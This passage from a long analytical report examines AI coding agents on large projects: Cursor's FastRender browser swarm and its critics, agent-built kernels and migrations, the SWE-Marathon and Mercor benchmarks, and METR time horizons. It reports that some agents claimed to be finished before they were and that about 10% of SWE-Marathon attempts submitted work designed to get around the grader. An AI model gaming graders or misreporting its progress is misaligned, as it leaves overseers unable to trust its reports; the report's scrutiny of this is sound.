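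5. It **runs the JavaScript**, the page's own programs. This one changes "three" to "two", which shortens the line, so the engine has to lay out and paint the paragraph again.

Public standards set out how nearly all of this should work, including what to do when a page's HTML contains mistakes. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that Lin, the Cursor engineer who started FastRender, wanted a task that was extremely ambitious but well specified. It also helped that anyone can see whether a web page displays correctly.

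Browser developers also share the Web Platform Tests, a huge collection of automatic checks. Later in 2026, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare used them to guide agents working on the company's own browser. In *Introducing Kitesurf*, Martinho, Constant and colleagues warn that these tests measure how well a browser follows web standards, which doesn't guarantee that it can handle real websites.

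### From one agent to a hierarchy

FastRender began in November 2025 as Lin's side project. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he first had Claude Opus 4.5 plan a browser engine without JavaScript, then kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the larger job, and often reported success when it was far from finished. He then divided the work into parts and manually started an agent on each. This was faster, but the results weren't much better.

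Lin switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. A single agent could now build a simple browser, but Lin thought it would take far too long to build a complete engine. Cursor turned the side project into official research on how to make many agents work together.

Lin's January post announcing the browser, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes three designs. In the first, all agents had equal status and shared a file that listed each agent's task. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that no other agent could change it at the same time. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

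Lin then tried optimistic writes. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its change would fail if the file had changed since it last read it. If two agents both saw that nobody was working on tables, the first to claim the job would get it and the second would have to read the file again. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult work. With no agent responsible for the whole browser, they made small, safe changes and went long periods without real progress.

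Equal status had worked better for Carlini's compiler agents, but there were only sixteen of them and their work was easier to divide.

The third design gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start other planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and worked only on that until it was finished. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. Lin credits this design with solving most of the coordination problems.

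His fuller report, published in February, shows that this took several attempts. In an early version, the slowest worker held up every cycle. Lin then gave most of the planning and management to a single agent and dropped the judge. That agent was soon overwhelmed. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed to be finished before it was.

In the final version, a root planner manages the whole project but writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and, when it finishes, sends the planner that assigned the work a note covering what it did and any doubts or surprises. Lin removed an agent that had checked and merged every worker's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The final design in the February report has no judge, so it is unclear whether one took part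 in the week-long run.

### A week without steering

At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, with around 300 on each large machine. The project accumulated nearly 30,000 commits (saved sets of changes) and over a million lines of Rust. Nobody could redirect the agents during a run. Lin told Willison he could only stop them.

He doesn't give the cost, but he says the agents used trillions of tokens. A run he showed during the interview suggests how the total grew so large. After 46 hours, nine planners were overseeing 111 active tasks, all on CSS, and the run had used 12.9 billion input tokens, if I have read the on-screen counter correctly. Carlini's entire compiler project used 2 billion input tokens.

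The agents had three main ways to check their work. They could consult the official standards, which Lin had included in the repository. The Rust compiler rejected many kinds of mistake before the program could run. GPT-5.2 can interpret images, so the harness took screenshots of finished pages and had the model compare them with a correct version.

These checks missed some things that a person would have noticed. Agents wrote code that was too slow until Lin imposed time limits. They also wrote code that used more and more memory or got stuck. When he told them to implement the standards, they spent time on features that websites rarely use. Lin blames his instructions for this.

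Lin also deliberately let the code break. If one worker renames a function, for example, every part of the browser that uses the old name stops compiling until somebody updates it. At first, he required every commit to be free of errors, but then a single typo could stop the whole swarm. Agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way, much as Carlini's agents did when they all hit the same bug in Linux.

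Lin therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterward. He says the number of errors stayed low and steady. That seems reasonable for a research project, but it means the newest code may not work at any given moment. Lin concluded in February that such a project needs a separate branch where an agent regularly repairs a copy of the code for release, but the January post didn't offer readers one.

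### What the browser could do

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note named after Lin's post, Willison (2026) describes building and running FastRender on a Mac on January 19, after Cursor had added instructions. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. The browser also garbled the name on its tab. Willison was impressed, and had not expected anyone to build a browser mostly with AI until 2029.

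In Lin's own demonstration a few days later, pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable, though a little slow to appear. JavaScript was off, as one agent had put it behind a setting because others were still writing that part of the browser. This is a large gap, because many modern websites need JavaScript to show their content or respond to a click.

### The version that didn't compile

The first serious criticism came two days after the announcement. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that an attempt to compile FastRender ended with 34 errors and that the project's automatic checks were also failing. The critic went through the last 100 commits and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly.

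Cursor's post included a video of the browser but no build instructions, and it didn't identify a version that worked. The critic pointed out that Cursor never said the browser was functional. The post combined a claim that agents were making "real progress" with a video that suggested a working program. The critic's minimum standard was that a browser should compile and display a trivial page, which seems fair.

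Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that the repository was a live experiment. He said the harness sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had when the post came out, but that the agents eventually got it working. He had since merged a newer version that fixed the builds. Another commenter asked him to show exactly what he had done and questioned who had made some of the commits. If someone had repaired the code by hand, that would weaken the claim that the agents could recover without help.

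The evidence doesn't prove some critics' conclusion that the browser had never worked. At the swarm's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits would take six minutes. With hundreds of agents changing the code, every version in that period could have contained an error even if no single error lasted long. The critic's test does show that someone who downloaded the browser after reading the announcement couldn't run it, which Cursor could easily have checked before publishing.

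### Borrowed parts

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced the browser on X in a post that drew over 6 million views. He wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*), which was about right. But he also said that the project had over 3 million lines of code and a from-scratch rendering engine that included HTML parsing, CSS, layout, text shaping and a custom JavaScript engine. A Hacker News commenter called nindalf quoted and checked this claim.

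Lin's post was more cautious. Lin described building a browser from scratch as the goal, put the code at just over a million lines, and did not say which parts the agents had written themselves. Readers who saw only Truell's version had good reason to feel misled, because the project's dependencies (outside code that it uses) included existing libraries for much of what he had named. Several of these libraries came from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started.

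| Part of the browser | Libraries it included | What Lin says the agents were writing |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | html5ever, from Servo | The DOM |
| CSS | cssparser and selectors, from Servo | The cascade, which decides between conflicting rules |
| Layout | Taffy, for two modern layout methods | Older methods, including tables |
| Text and painting | HarfBuzz and Skia | The text and paint systems around them |
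| JavaScript | QuickJS | A separate engine, still unfinished |

nindalf called the result Servo "with extra steps". This goes too far in the other direction. Taffy's author joined the discussion and confirmed that FastRender used Taffy for the two modern methods, but thought the code for the older ones was custom, if similar to Servo's. (He also said that Servo laid out Google's home page better than FastRender did in Cursor's own screenshot.) Willison had noticed that the obvious display errors were themselves a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine.

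Lin accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts, and he had started removing them. He suggested that a "from scratch" browser might reasonably use any library that other major browsers use. That rule would allow HarfBuzz and Skia but not Taffy or QuickJS.

The agents chose almost all the libraries themselves, because Lin hadn't told them which ones not to use. One agent added QuickJS as a stopgap while others worked on the custom JavaScript engine, and planned to remove it later. Lin insisted that the custom engine was real, though it was built on a copy of a JavaScript parser from one of his personal projects. nindalf challenged him to show it running a well-known test page. Another commenter tried the page in FastRender and posted a screenshot, which nindalf took as proof that no JavaScript was running. This is consistent with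 what Lin told Willison a few days later.

In a later run, Lin listed the libraries that the agents must not use, and he says this solved the problem.

### A Servo maintainer's verdict

A Servo maintainer who posts as polyglotfacto had a more basic objection, that the agents had designed the browser badly. He picked out the code that decides when to redraw the screen and said its structure "makes zero sense".

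A browser works through a queue of tasks, such as responding to a click. After each task, the HTML standard requires it to run any small jobs that the page's JavaScript has left waiting. The agents' notes treated redrawing the screen as different from an ordinary task, but the standard defines it as one, so the browser has to run the waiting jobs after redrawing too. A browser that gets this wrong could run parts of a page's program in the wrong order. With JavaScript switched off, no screenshot would have revealed the mistake, and the code would still compile. The agents made the mistake even though they had the standard in their repository.

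polyglotfacto concluded that Cursor's approach could never produce a working browser. In his view, people have to decide on the design at every level, and an expert should regularly review an agent's work on one feature at a time. He doesn't think a judge agent can replace a human who is responsible for the code.

Lin conceded in February that the first version's design couldn't grow into a full browser, which he blamed on a poor initial specification. In the later run, the agents reorganized the whole project into many separate packages. The code was badly broken when they started, and they had it mostly working again within a few days. If Lin's account is right, unsupervised agents can repair a badly broken codebase, though his account doesn't show that they would have noticed the bad design without new instructions.

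### Cursor's migration and video renderer

The January post also describes two jobs on Cursor's own software. In the first, agents moved its code from Solid to React, two toolkits for building web interfaces. The work took over three weeks, adding about 266,000 lines and deleting about 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review. Just reading the added lines would take one person more than 500 hours, assuming a speed of 500 lines an hour.

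In the second, an agent rewrote a video renderer in Rust, made it 25 times as fast, and added smooth zooming and panning that follow the user's cursor. Cursor had already merged this code when the post came out. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* adds that slow rendering had been holding up the product's release, and that the new version produced exactly the same images as the old one.

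The renderer is much smaller than the browser, but it is better evidence that agents can do useful work. The agent had an existing program to match, the benefit was easy to measure, and Cursor accepted the code into its own product. The February update lists the renderer among the work that Cursor had merged but doesn't mention the migration. The update gives only a few examples, so the omission doesn't mean that Cursor abandoned the migration.

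The same update says that long-running agents produced much larger pull requests than Cursor's other agents, and that users merged them at a similar rate. One of Cursor's own pull requests was a 10,000-line change to control which websites a program may contact. Cursor ran a large test suite on it and found very few faults, and most of the follow-up work was on things the original request hadn't specified.

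### A rebuilt swarm

By July, Cursor was describing FastRender more modestly. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* calls it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Cursor had redesigned the swarm and compared the old and new versions by having each write a copy of the database SQLite in Rust. The agents got the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access.

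The differences were especially large when xAI's Grok 4.5 did all the work:

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict happens when two agents change the same lines and somebody has to decide which version to keep. In January, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents could work on the browser "with minimal conflicts". The new figures suggest that the original method was less robust than it sounded, though they don't contradict him, because the model and the project were different this time.

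The old swarm's 54 packages included three that did the same job. Lin calls this "split-brain" design, where two planners with no information about each other solve the same problem. FastRender may have had the same fault, since one critic found two definitions of vertical alignment in different files.

In the new swarm, planners have to make sure that no two branches of the project settle the same question, and agents record their decisions in shared documents. When two changes collide, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict. If a file gets too big, the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it. Several reviewers, each given different information, also look for mistakes. Lin tested all these measures together, so it is hard to say which helped most.

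Cursor graded the databases on millions of queries from SQLite's tests, which the agents never saw. With four combinations of models, the new swarm got between 73% and 85% right after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four new versions later reached 100%. These tests check whether a database gives the right answers, but not how fast it is or whether it would protect data in a power cut.

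The new swarm also wrote far less code. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. A large part of the old swarm's code was therefore probably unnecessary, and FastRender's million lines may be due more to how the swarm worked than to how much of a browser it had built.

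The choice of models affected cost much more than quality. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339.

### Smaller and newer browsers

The critic who couldn't compile FastRender later built a browser with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust. By then, Willison estimated that FastRender had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The critic's browser used no outside Rust libraries, only the text and image tools that come with the operating system. It displayed Willison's blog well, apart from one missing image.

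The smaller project shows that displaying a few pages reasonably well doesn't require thousands of agents. But an experienced programmer directed its agent throughout, while FastRender's agents had no such direction. FastRender's agents were also attempting more, including a JavaScript engine.

Human direction has worked well on more demanding parts of a browser too. According to an account that Willison quotes, a developer of the independent browser Ladybird used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust. He chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of short prompts. The new code had to produce exactly the same output as the old. The work took two weeks instead of the several months he would have needed by hand.

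Cloudflare developed its browser, Kitesurf, much as polyglotfacto recommended. People worked on the design and reviewed the agents' approach, while the agents worked through features the team selected. The team also reused Firefox's CSS code and parts of another open-source engine. After twelve weeks, Kitesurf passed more than 215,000 of the Web Platform Tests and could display Wikipedia and much of Cloudflare's control panel, but not play video. Cloudflare designed it for AI agents, which can use a page even if it looks slightly wrong.

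The closest successor to Cursor's experiment is a personal project. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) describes having Claude write a browser from scratch since early October, to see how a fully autonomous system behaves on a large job. After seven weeks, the browser could display a post on X. X depends heavily on JavaScript, so this browser can probably do things that FastRender couldn't in January, but a single screenshot doesn't show how well it works on other sites.

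## Can agents build other large systems, such as an operating system or a commercial product?

Agents have built operating systems that start up and copies of commercial web products with most of the features in place, but the only evidence of how well the most ambitious builds work is the builder's own account. Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 provide better-tested evidence. In one, no agent succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts at large projects. In the other, the best agents' products passed about three-quarters of the checks, but nearly every online shop that the agents built could sell a single item to two customers.

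### An operating system in eight days

An operating system runs a computer's other programs. Its kernel divides memory and processor time among them and stops them from interfering with each other. It controls the screen, disk and network through software called drivers. Bugs in this kind of code can be hard to find because some appear only on certain hardware or when two events happen at almost the same moment.

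In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had built an operating system. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked for the system and the model started 1,000 agents, which finished it in about eight days. The system can run on a laptop, has network access and includes a sidebar for using Claude.

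How impressive this is depends on how much the agents wrote themselves. Network access requires a driver and a good deal of code for network protocols, and the sidebar presumably needs encrypted connections too. But free versions of all these parts exist, and FastRender's agents borrowed a lot of existing code when nobody told them not to. A system that runs on one laptop may also need drivers for only one set of hardware. Deutscher doesn't say whether the agents wrote a new kernel or built a new desktop on top of the Linux kernel, which would be a much smaller achievement. Deutscher also doesn't give the amount of code, the cost or a place to download the system.

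The 1,000 agents would have cost roughly $770,000 at Fable 5.2's list prices if they had all worked for eight days at the same rate as Carlini's 16 compiler agents. Each of those took in about 9 million tokens a day and produced about 600,000. The actual cost may have been far lower, since many of the 1,000 agents may have worked only briefly and developers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

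It is also unclear how much the engineer contributed beyond a single request. Carlini didn't write any of the compiler either, but his tests were essential to it.

### A kernel in 38 minutes

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes one developer's much smaller project in more detail. The title is exaggerated. Claude Fable 5 wrote a minimal kernel organized like NT, the design underneath modern Windows. After 38 minutes, the kernel started up and passed its built-in tests, but it couldn't load or run any other program.

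The follow-up post, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, explains how the work went so fast. The agent divided the kernel into seven tasks and worked through them in an order that let each rely on the ones before it. It hit two hard bugs, both involving activities that run at the same time. The post acknowledges that the headline is false if "kernel" means the real Windows kernel, which has millions of lines of code.

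The developer then left for about three and a half hours. Afterward the agent spent 13 minutes fixing a timeout in the testing program. The built-in tests had passed despite this fault, which had appeared only in an interactive terminal.

Another developer has attempted something closer to a full replacement for Windows. *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* (Tyson, 2026) reports on LiberNT, a free operating system made with AI for three families of processor. Its GPL 3.0 license entitles anyone who receives the program to its source code, so outsiders can inspect it. The project promises reliable, stable and efficient performance. A good first test would be to install it on several ordinary PCs and see which Windows programs run.

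Monperrus's TinyMonOS is more modest but has a more useful public record of its bugs.

### Moving 50 million lines

Anthropic's claim that its new models helped its engineers with "otherwise-infeasible" migrations is also hard to assess, because it doesn't specify how much of the work people did. "Infeasible" probably means too expensive or too slow, since a company with enough engineers and time could complete almost any migration.

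When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said that Stripe, a payments company, had used the model for a migration across a 50-million-line Ruby codebase. Stripe reported that the migration took a day and would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

The 50 million lines are the size of the codebase, not of the change. If a migration replaced an old command that appeared once in every thousand lines, the agent would have to edit 50,000 lines, many of them in nearly the same way. An agent would be useful for this because the job is tedious for people, but it would take much less design than writing 50,000 new lines. The two months are also an estimate, because nobody did that work.

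Stripe is a customer, so its report is somewhat better evidence than Anthropic's account of its own engineers, though Anthropic chose which customers to quote. Neither claim covers how much checking the code needed afterward, which was also unclear for Cursor's migration.

Here is what these accounts establish about the three builds with the most detail:

| | Fable 5.2's operating system | Stripe's migration | The 38-minute kernel |
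|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | One engineer's request | The existing program | The general design of the NT kernel |
| **What checked the work** | Unclear | Unclear | Tests built into the kernel |
| **What people did** | Made the request; any later steering is unclear | Unclear | One developer, absent for much of the session |
| **Time or cost** | 1,000 agents, about eight days | One day | 51 minutes of work |
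| **Who tested the result** | No outside test reported | Stripe, by its own report | Its developer |

The only evidence for all three results is the account of the builder or, for Stripe, the customer. The results may still be true, and the compiler did turn out to do much of what Carlini had said. But outsiders also found faults in the compiler within hours, and they can't test a system this way unless they can run it.

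### Showpieces turned into tests

Benchmarks can supply the missing checks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large projects and graded the results with hidden tests. Some of the projects are based on earlier demonstrations. One is to write a C compiler in Rust, for which the paper cites Anthropic's compiler. Another is to rebuild Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, as Cloudflare had reported doing with AI in a week.

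Eight of the tasks are to reproduce existing software, five are to clone commercial products, five involve machine learning and two are optimization problems. The researchers estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while the agents had two to ten hours.

The largest task is to rewrite Kubernetes, which manages programs spread across many computers. The reference version has about 216,000 lines of code. To complete the task, the agent's version has to pass all of roughly 3,600 tests.

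Another task is to build a workplace chat service like Slack that runs on three servers. Messages in each channel must have consecutive numbers even if people post through different servers at the same instant. If one server crashes, the other two must keep working. The agent also has to build a usable website. Ordinary tests check usability poorly, so a second AI agent opens the site in a browser and tries to sign up, find a channel and send a message.

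In one attempt, nobody could use the chat service because the registration window stayed open and blocked everything behind it. The servers still passed their tests, so testing only the servers would have missed the problem.

People wrote the instructions, the tests and a working solution for each task, but they didn't help the agents during the runs. One long attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full run of the benchmark costs tens of thousands. The researchers graded the runs themselves, but they have published the tasks, the evaluation code and the agents' logs, so others can check the grading.

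### Why most attempts failed

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at every task, and none reached a 30% success rate. The newest models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result is about six months out of date.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 sort 526 of the failures by cause, based on their records. In 42%, the agent submitted code that didn't work. In another 31%, it ran out of time. The rest involved attempts to cheat (15%), stopping too early (8%) or poor checking of its own work (4%). This analysis left out the product clones.

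The timeouts are partly a result of the rules, because the agents didn't know how long they had. A programmer who knew they had two hours rather than ten would plan differently, and would probably try to finish a working version before the deadline.

In 524 of the 526 failures, GPT-5.5 also found a weakness in how the agent had tested its work. This is nearly true by definition, because when a program fails the hidden tests, better testing by the agent could usually have found the fault. The finding therefore doesn't show that the problem is easy to fix.

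Long sessions often went badly. One agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of attempts with little repetition, but only 3.2% of those with the longest repeated runs. In Terminus 2, none of the 71 graded attempts in which the harness had to summarize the record succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The repetition and summaries may have hurt the agents' work, but these figures don't show that they did, because hard tasks also make agents get stuck and produce long records.

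Agents took at least one step toward cheating, such as opening a file that held a solution, in 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts. In 132 attempts, or about 10%, the agent submitted work designed to get around the grader. The rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark caught all 132, but these are only the cases that the researchers identified, and a cheat that left no trace would look like a success.

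### Twelve commercial products from scratch

The paper's failure analysis didn't cover the product clones, so Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, built a benchmark of them. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks based on well-known business products usually sold by subscription, including the scheduling service Calendly, the online shop builder Shopify, the design tool Figma and Google Docs.

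The agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification. The specification names the product and describes in detail the requests that other programs can send it, but leaves the internal design to the agent. Unlike a MirrorCode agent, it can't experiment with the original program, although the model probably knows a lot about such famous products from its training.

Half the score comes from 39 to 187 hidden tests of how the product responds to requests. For the other half, an AI agent uses the finished product in a browser and records whether it could complete each step on a list. Before accepting a task, Mercor's experts had to write a solution that scored 100% on both halves in three separate grading runs.

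Each of eight models made three attempts at every product:

| Model | Hidden tests | Browser | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 78% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 67% | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 17% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 20% | 27% |

These scores are much higher than those on the original SWE-Marathon, but Mercor gives credit for each check a product passes, while SWE-Marathon requires an agent to pass them all. Mercor doesn't report how many of the 288 attempts produced a complete product.

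The two halves of the score, hidden tests and browser checks, catch different faults. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, which keeps track of a company's customers and sales, passed about 85% of the hidden tests but only 14% of the browser checks. The copies could handle contacts and deals, but users couldn't reach those features through the website. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes built a website that appeared to complete an action when the program had recorded it wrongly or not at all.

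### Selling the last item twice

The agents' products passed 79% of the tests for standard features such as logging in. They passed 50% when two things happened at once and 43% when the answer depended on dates and times.

An invented fragment of an online shop shows the first problem:

```python
if stock > 0:
    stock = stock - 1
    confirm_order()
```

This works if customers arrive one at a time. But if two people click "buy" together when one item is left, the program may read the stock as 1 for both requests before reducing it for either. Both customers then get a confirmation for the same item. To prevent this, the program has to lock the stock record so that the second request waits until the first has finished.

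In 22 of the 24 attempts to copy Shopify, the finished shop sold its last item twice. In 16 of the 24 copies of Calendly, two people could book the same time slot. Neither a test that sends one request at a time nor a developer clicking through a demonstration would find these faults.

Other mistakes involved time. Eighteen of the Calendly copies offered appointments during the hour skipped when clocks go forward in spring. In the copies of Rippling, which manages staff records, small errors in calculating how fast employees earn leave led to wrong balances later.

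Many products also accepted requests they should have refused. In 23 of 24 attempts, the copy of Notion, a tool for notes and databases, accepted badly formed dates or other invalid values. In 18 of the 24 copies of Figma, users could open other people's private workspaces. The Figma flaw is more serious because a business couldn't safely release a product that exposed its customers' files.

### How far to trust Mercor's results

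Chauhan and colleagues conclude that agents are good at standard features and poor at the features that make each product distinctive, but their main comparison exaggerates the difference. For each product, they compared the group of tests that agents handled best with the group that agents handled worst. Picking the two extremes would produce a gap even if the distinctive features were no harder than the rest.

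Some of the low scores may not measure the distinctive features. In the comparison, Zapier and HubSpot score 0% and Notion scores 2%, the same as their scores on user interface tests. The text describes Notion's 2% as a result for validation, or rejecting bad input, but a separate breakdown puts validation at 6%. When eight models all score zero on a group of tests, the tests may require a detail that the specification leaves out, as happened in SWE-bench Pro. However, Mercor audited its grading, and the counts of double sales and exposed workspaces don't depend on this comparison.

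The choice of harness may also have affected the scores. Mercor ran every model in Terminus, but some models might build better products in their own company's harness. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 typically used 4.8 million tokens per attempt in OpenAI's Codex but only 400,000 in Terminus 2, which comes from the same project as Terminus. Mercor also left out Claude Fable 5, which was already available, so the top score may understate what agents could do even in August.

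Mercor doesn't give the cost of its runs, and no outside group seems to have repeated them. The company could benefit from results that show developers where their models need more training data. It proposes testing finished products with groups of simulated users, such as shoppers competing for the same stock. This would be useful because real customers often use a product at the same time.

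## Why do benchmarks and open-ended projects give different pictures?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had built an operating system, but Hong found that same month that the model's ordinary work fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Earlier that year, Claude Opus 4.6 failed about two in five tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but 16 copies of it wrote a compiler that could build Linux.

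These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | MirrorCode | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | An issue, or detailed requirements in Pro | A written instruction | A working program, its manual and sample tests | The C language, with GCC for comparison | Public web standards |
| **Verifier** | Hidden tests | Hidden tests of the system's final state | Exact match with the original's output | Test suites, real programs and GCC | The Rust compiler, and a model that compared screenshots |
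| **Size** | 33 changed lines on average at first, 107 in Pro | One technical job | A whole program, such as one of 16,000 lines | About 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| **Budget for one attempt** | $2 in some early runs on Pro, later no cost cap | Up to 8 hours in version 4.0 | Usually up to 1 billion tokens | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens, cost unpublished |
| **Human part** | Prepared the tasks | Prepared the tasks | Chose the programs and prepared the tests | Built the tests and got stuck agents moving again | Designed the swarm, but didn't steer it during the run |
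| **Standard of success** | Every test passes | The tests pass | Every test passes | It compiles real programs | It displays real pages |
| **Number of runs** | 500 tasks in Verified, 731 in Pro | 66 tasks, five attempts at each | 132 public tasks | One published, plus attempts with older models | One published |

Any two columns differ in more than one row, so we can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters most. There is some separate evidence on length, the verifier and the budget.

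### Does length explain it?

A longer job gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so agents ought to do worse on the big projects. METR's time horizon puts a number on this. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

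```
p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

Here `p` is the chance of success, `t` is how long the task takes a person, `h` is the time horizon, and `b` sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When `t` equals `h`, the fraction is 1 and `p` is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of eight hours:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success if b = 1 | Chance of success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
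| 2 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.8% | 0.006% |

A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work, and Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write a compiler as capable as Anthropic's in that time. On either curve, the agent should have had almost no chance of succeeding. Even with a time horizon of 27 hours, its chance would be only 2.6% if b = 1. Ajeya Cotra of METR also writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the compiler and browser went better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest.

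One reason is that human hours are a poor measure of a task's length when the work can be split among people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the compiler project was like this, with hundreds of failing tests that agents could fix one by one. Only the work on the Linux kernel couldn't be split up, until Carlini found a way to do it. The compiler still needed a coherent design, so it was more than a set of small jobs, but in this sense it was probably a good deal shorter than six months of human work implies.

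### METR's November figures

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Growth used to be slower, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since GPT-2 in 2019.

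The 27 hours is how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance of completing every 27-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

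The human times are uncertain too. METR's contractors start each task with little background, like a new hire, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an estimate. METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on its earlier set of tasks. That set has only 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, according to Cotra.

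*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. If METR's times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles the time horizons of old and new models alike.

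The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

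### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly described, and a program can grade most of them. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and they also did worse later, when METR's staff judged whole patches.

OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest that this matters a lot. Without human help, its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That implies a time horizon of roughly two to four hours, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours.

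Agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work within OpenAI. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. A training-run check is a narrow job with a fairly clear answer, while inference code has to fit into a large system and run fast.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor clearly defined tasks because their designers need results that a machine can mark as right or wrong. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

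The direction of this gap is believable, but its size is doubtful. Naam's estimates convert a general index of AI ability into time horizons, so they aren't METR's measurements. The people at OpenAI and Google also know their systems well, so work that takes them two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. Finally, if a quarter of real tasks depend on information that the agent can't get, no agent can meet an 80% standard, even on short tasks.

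### How a verifier makes up for length

Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the project's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

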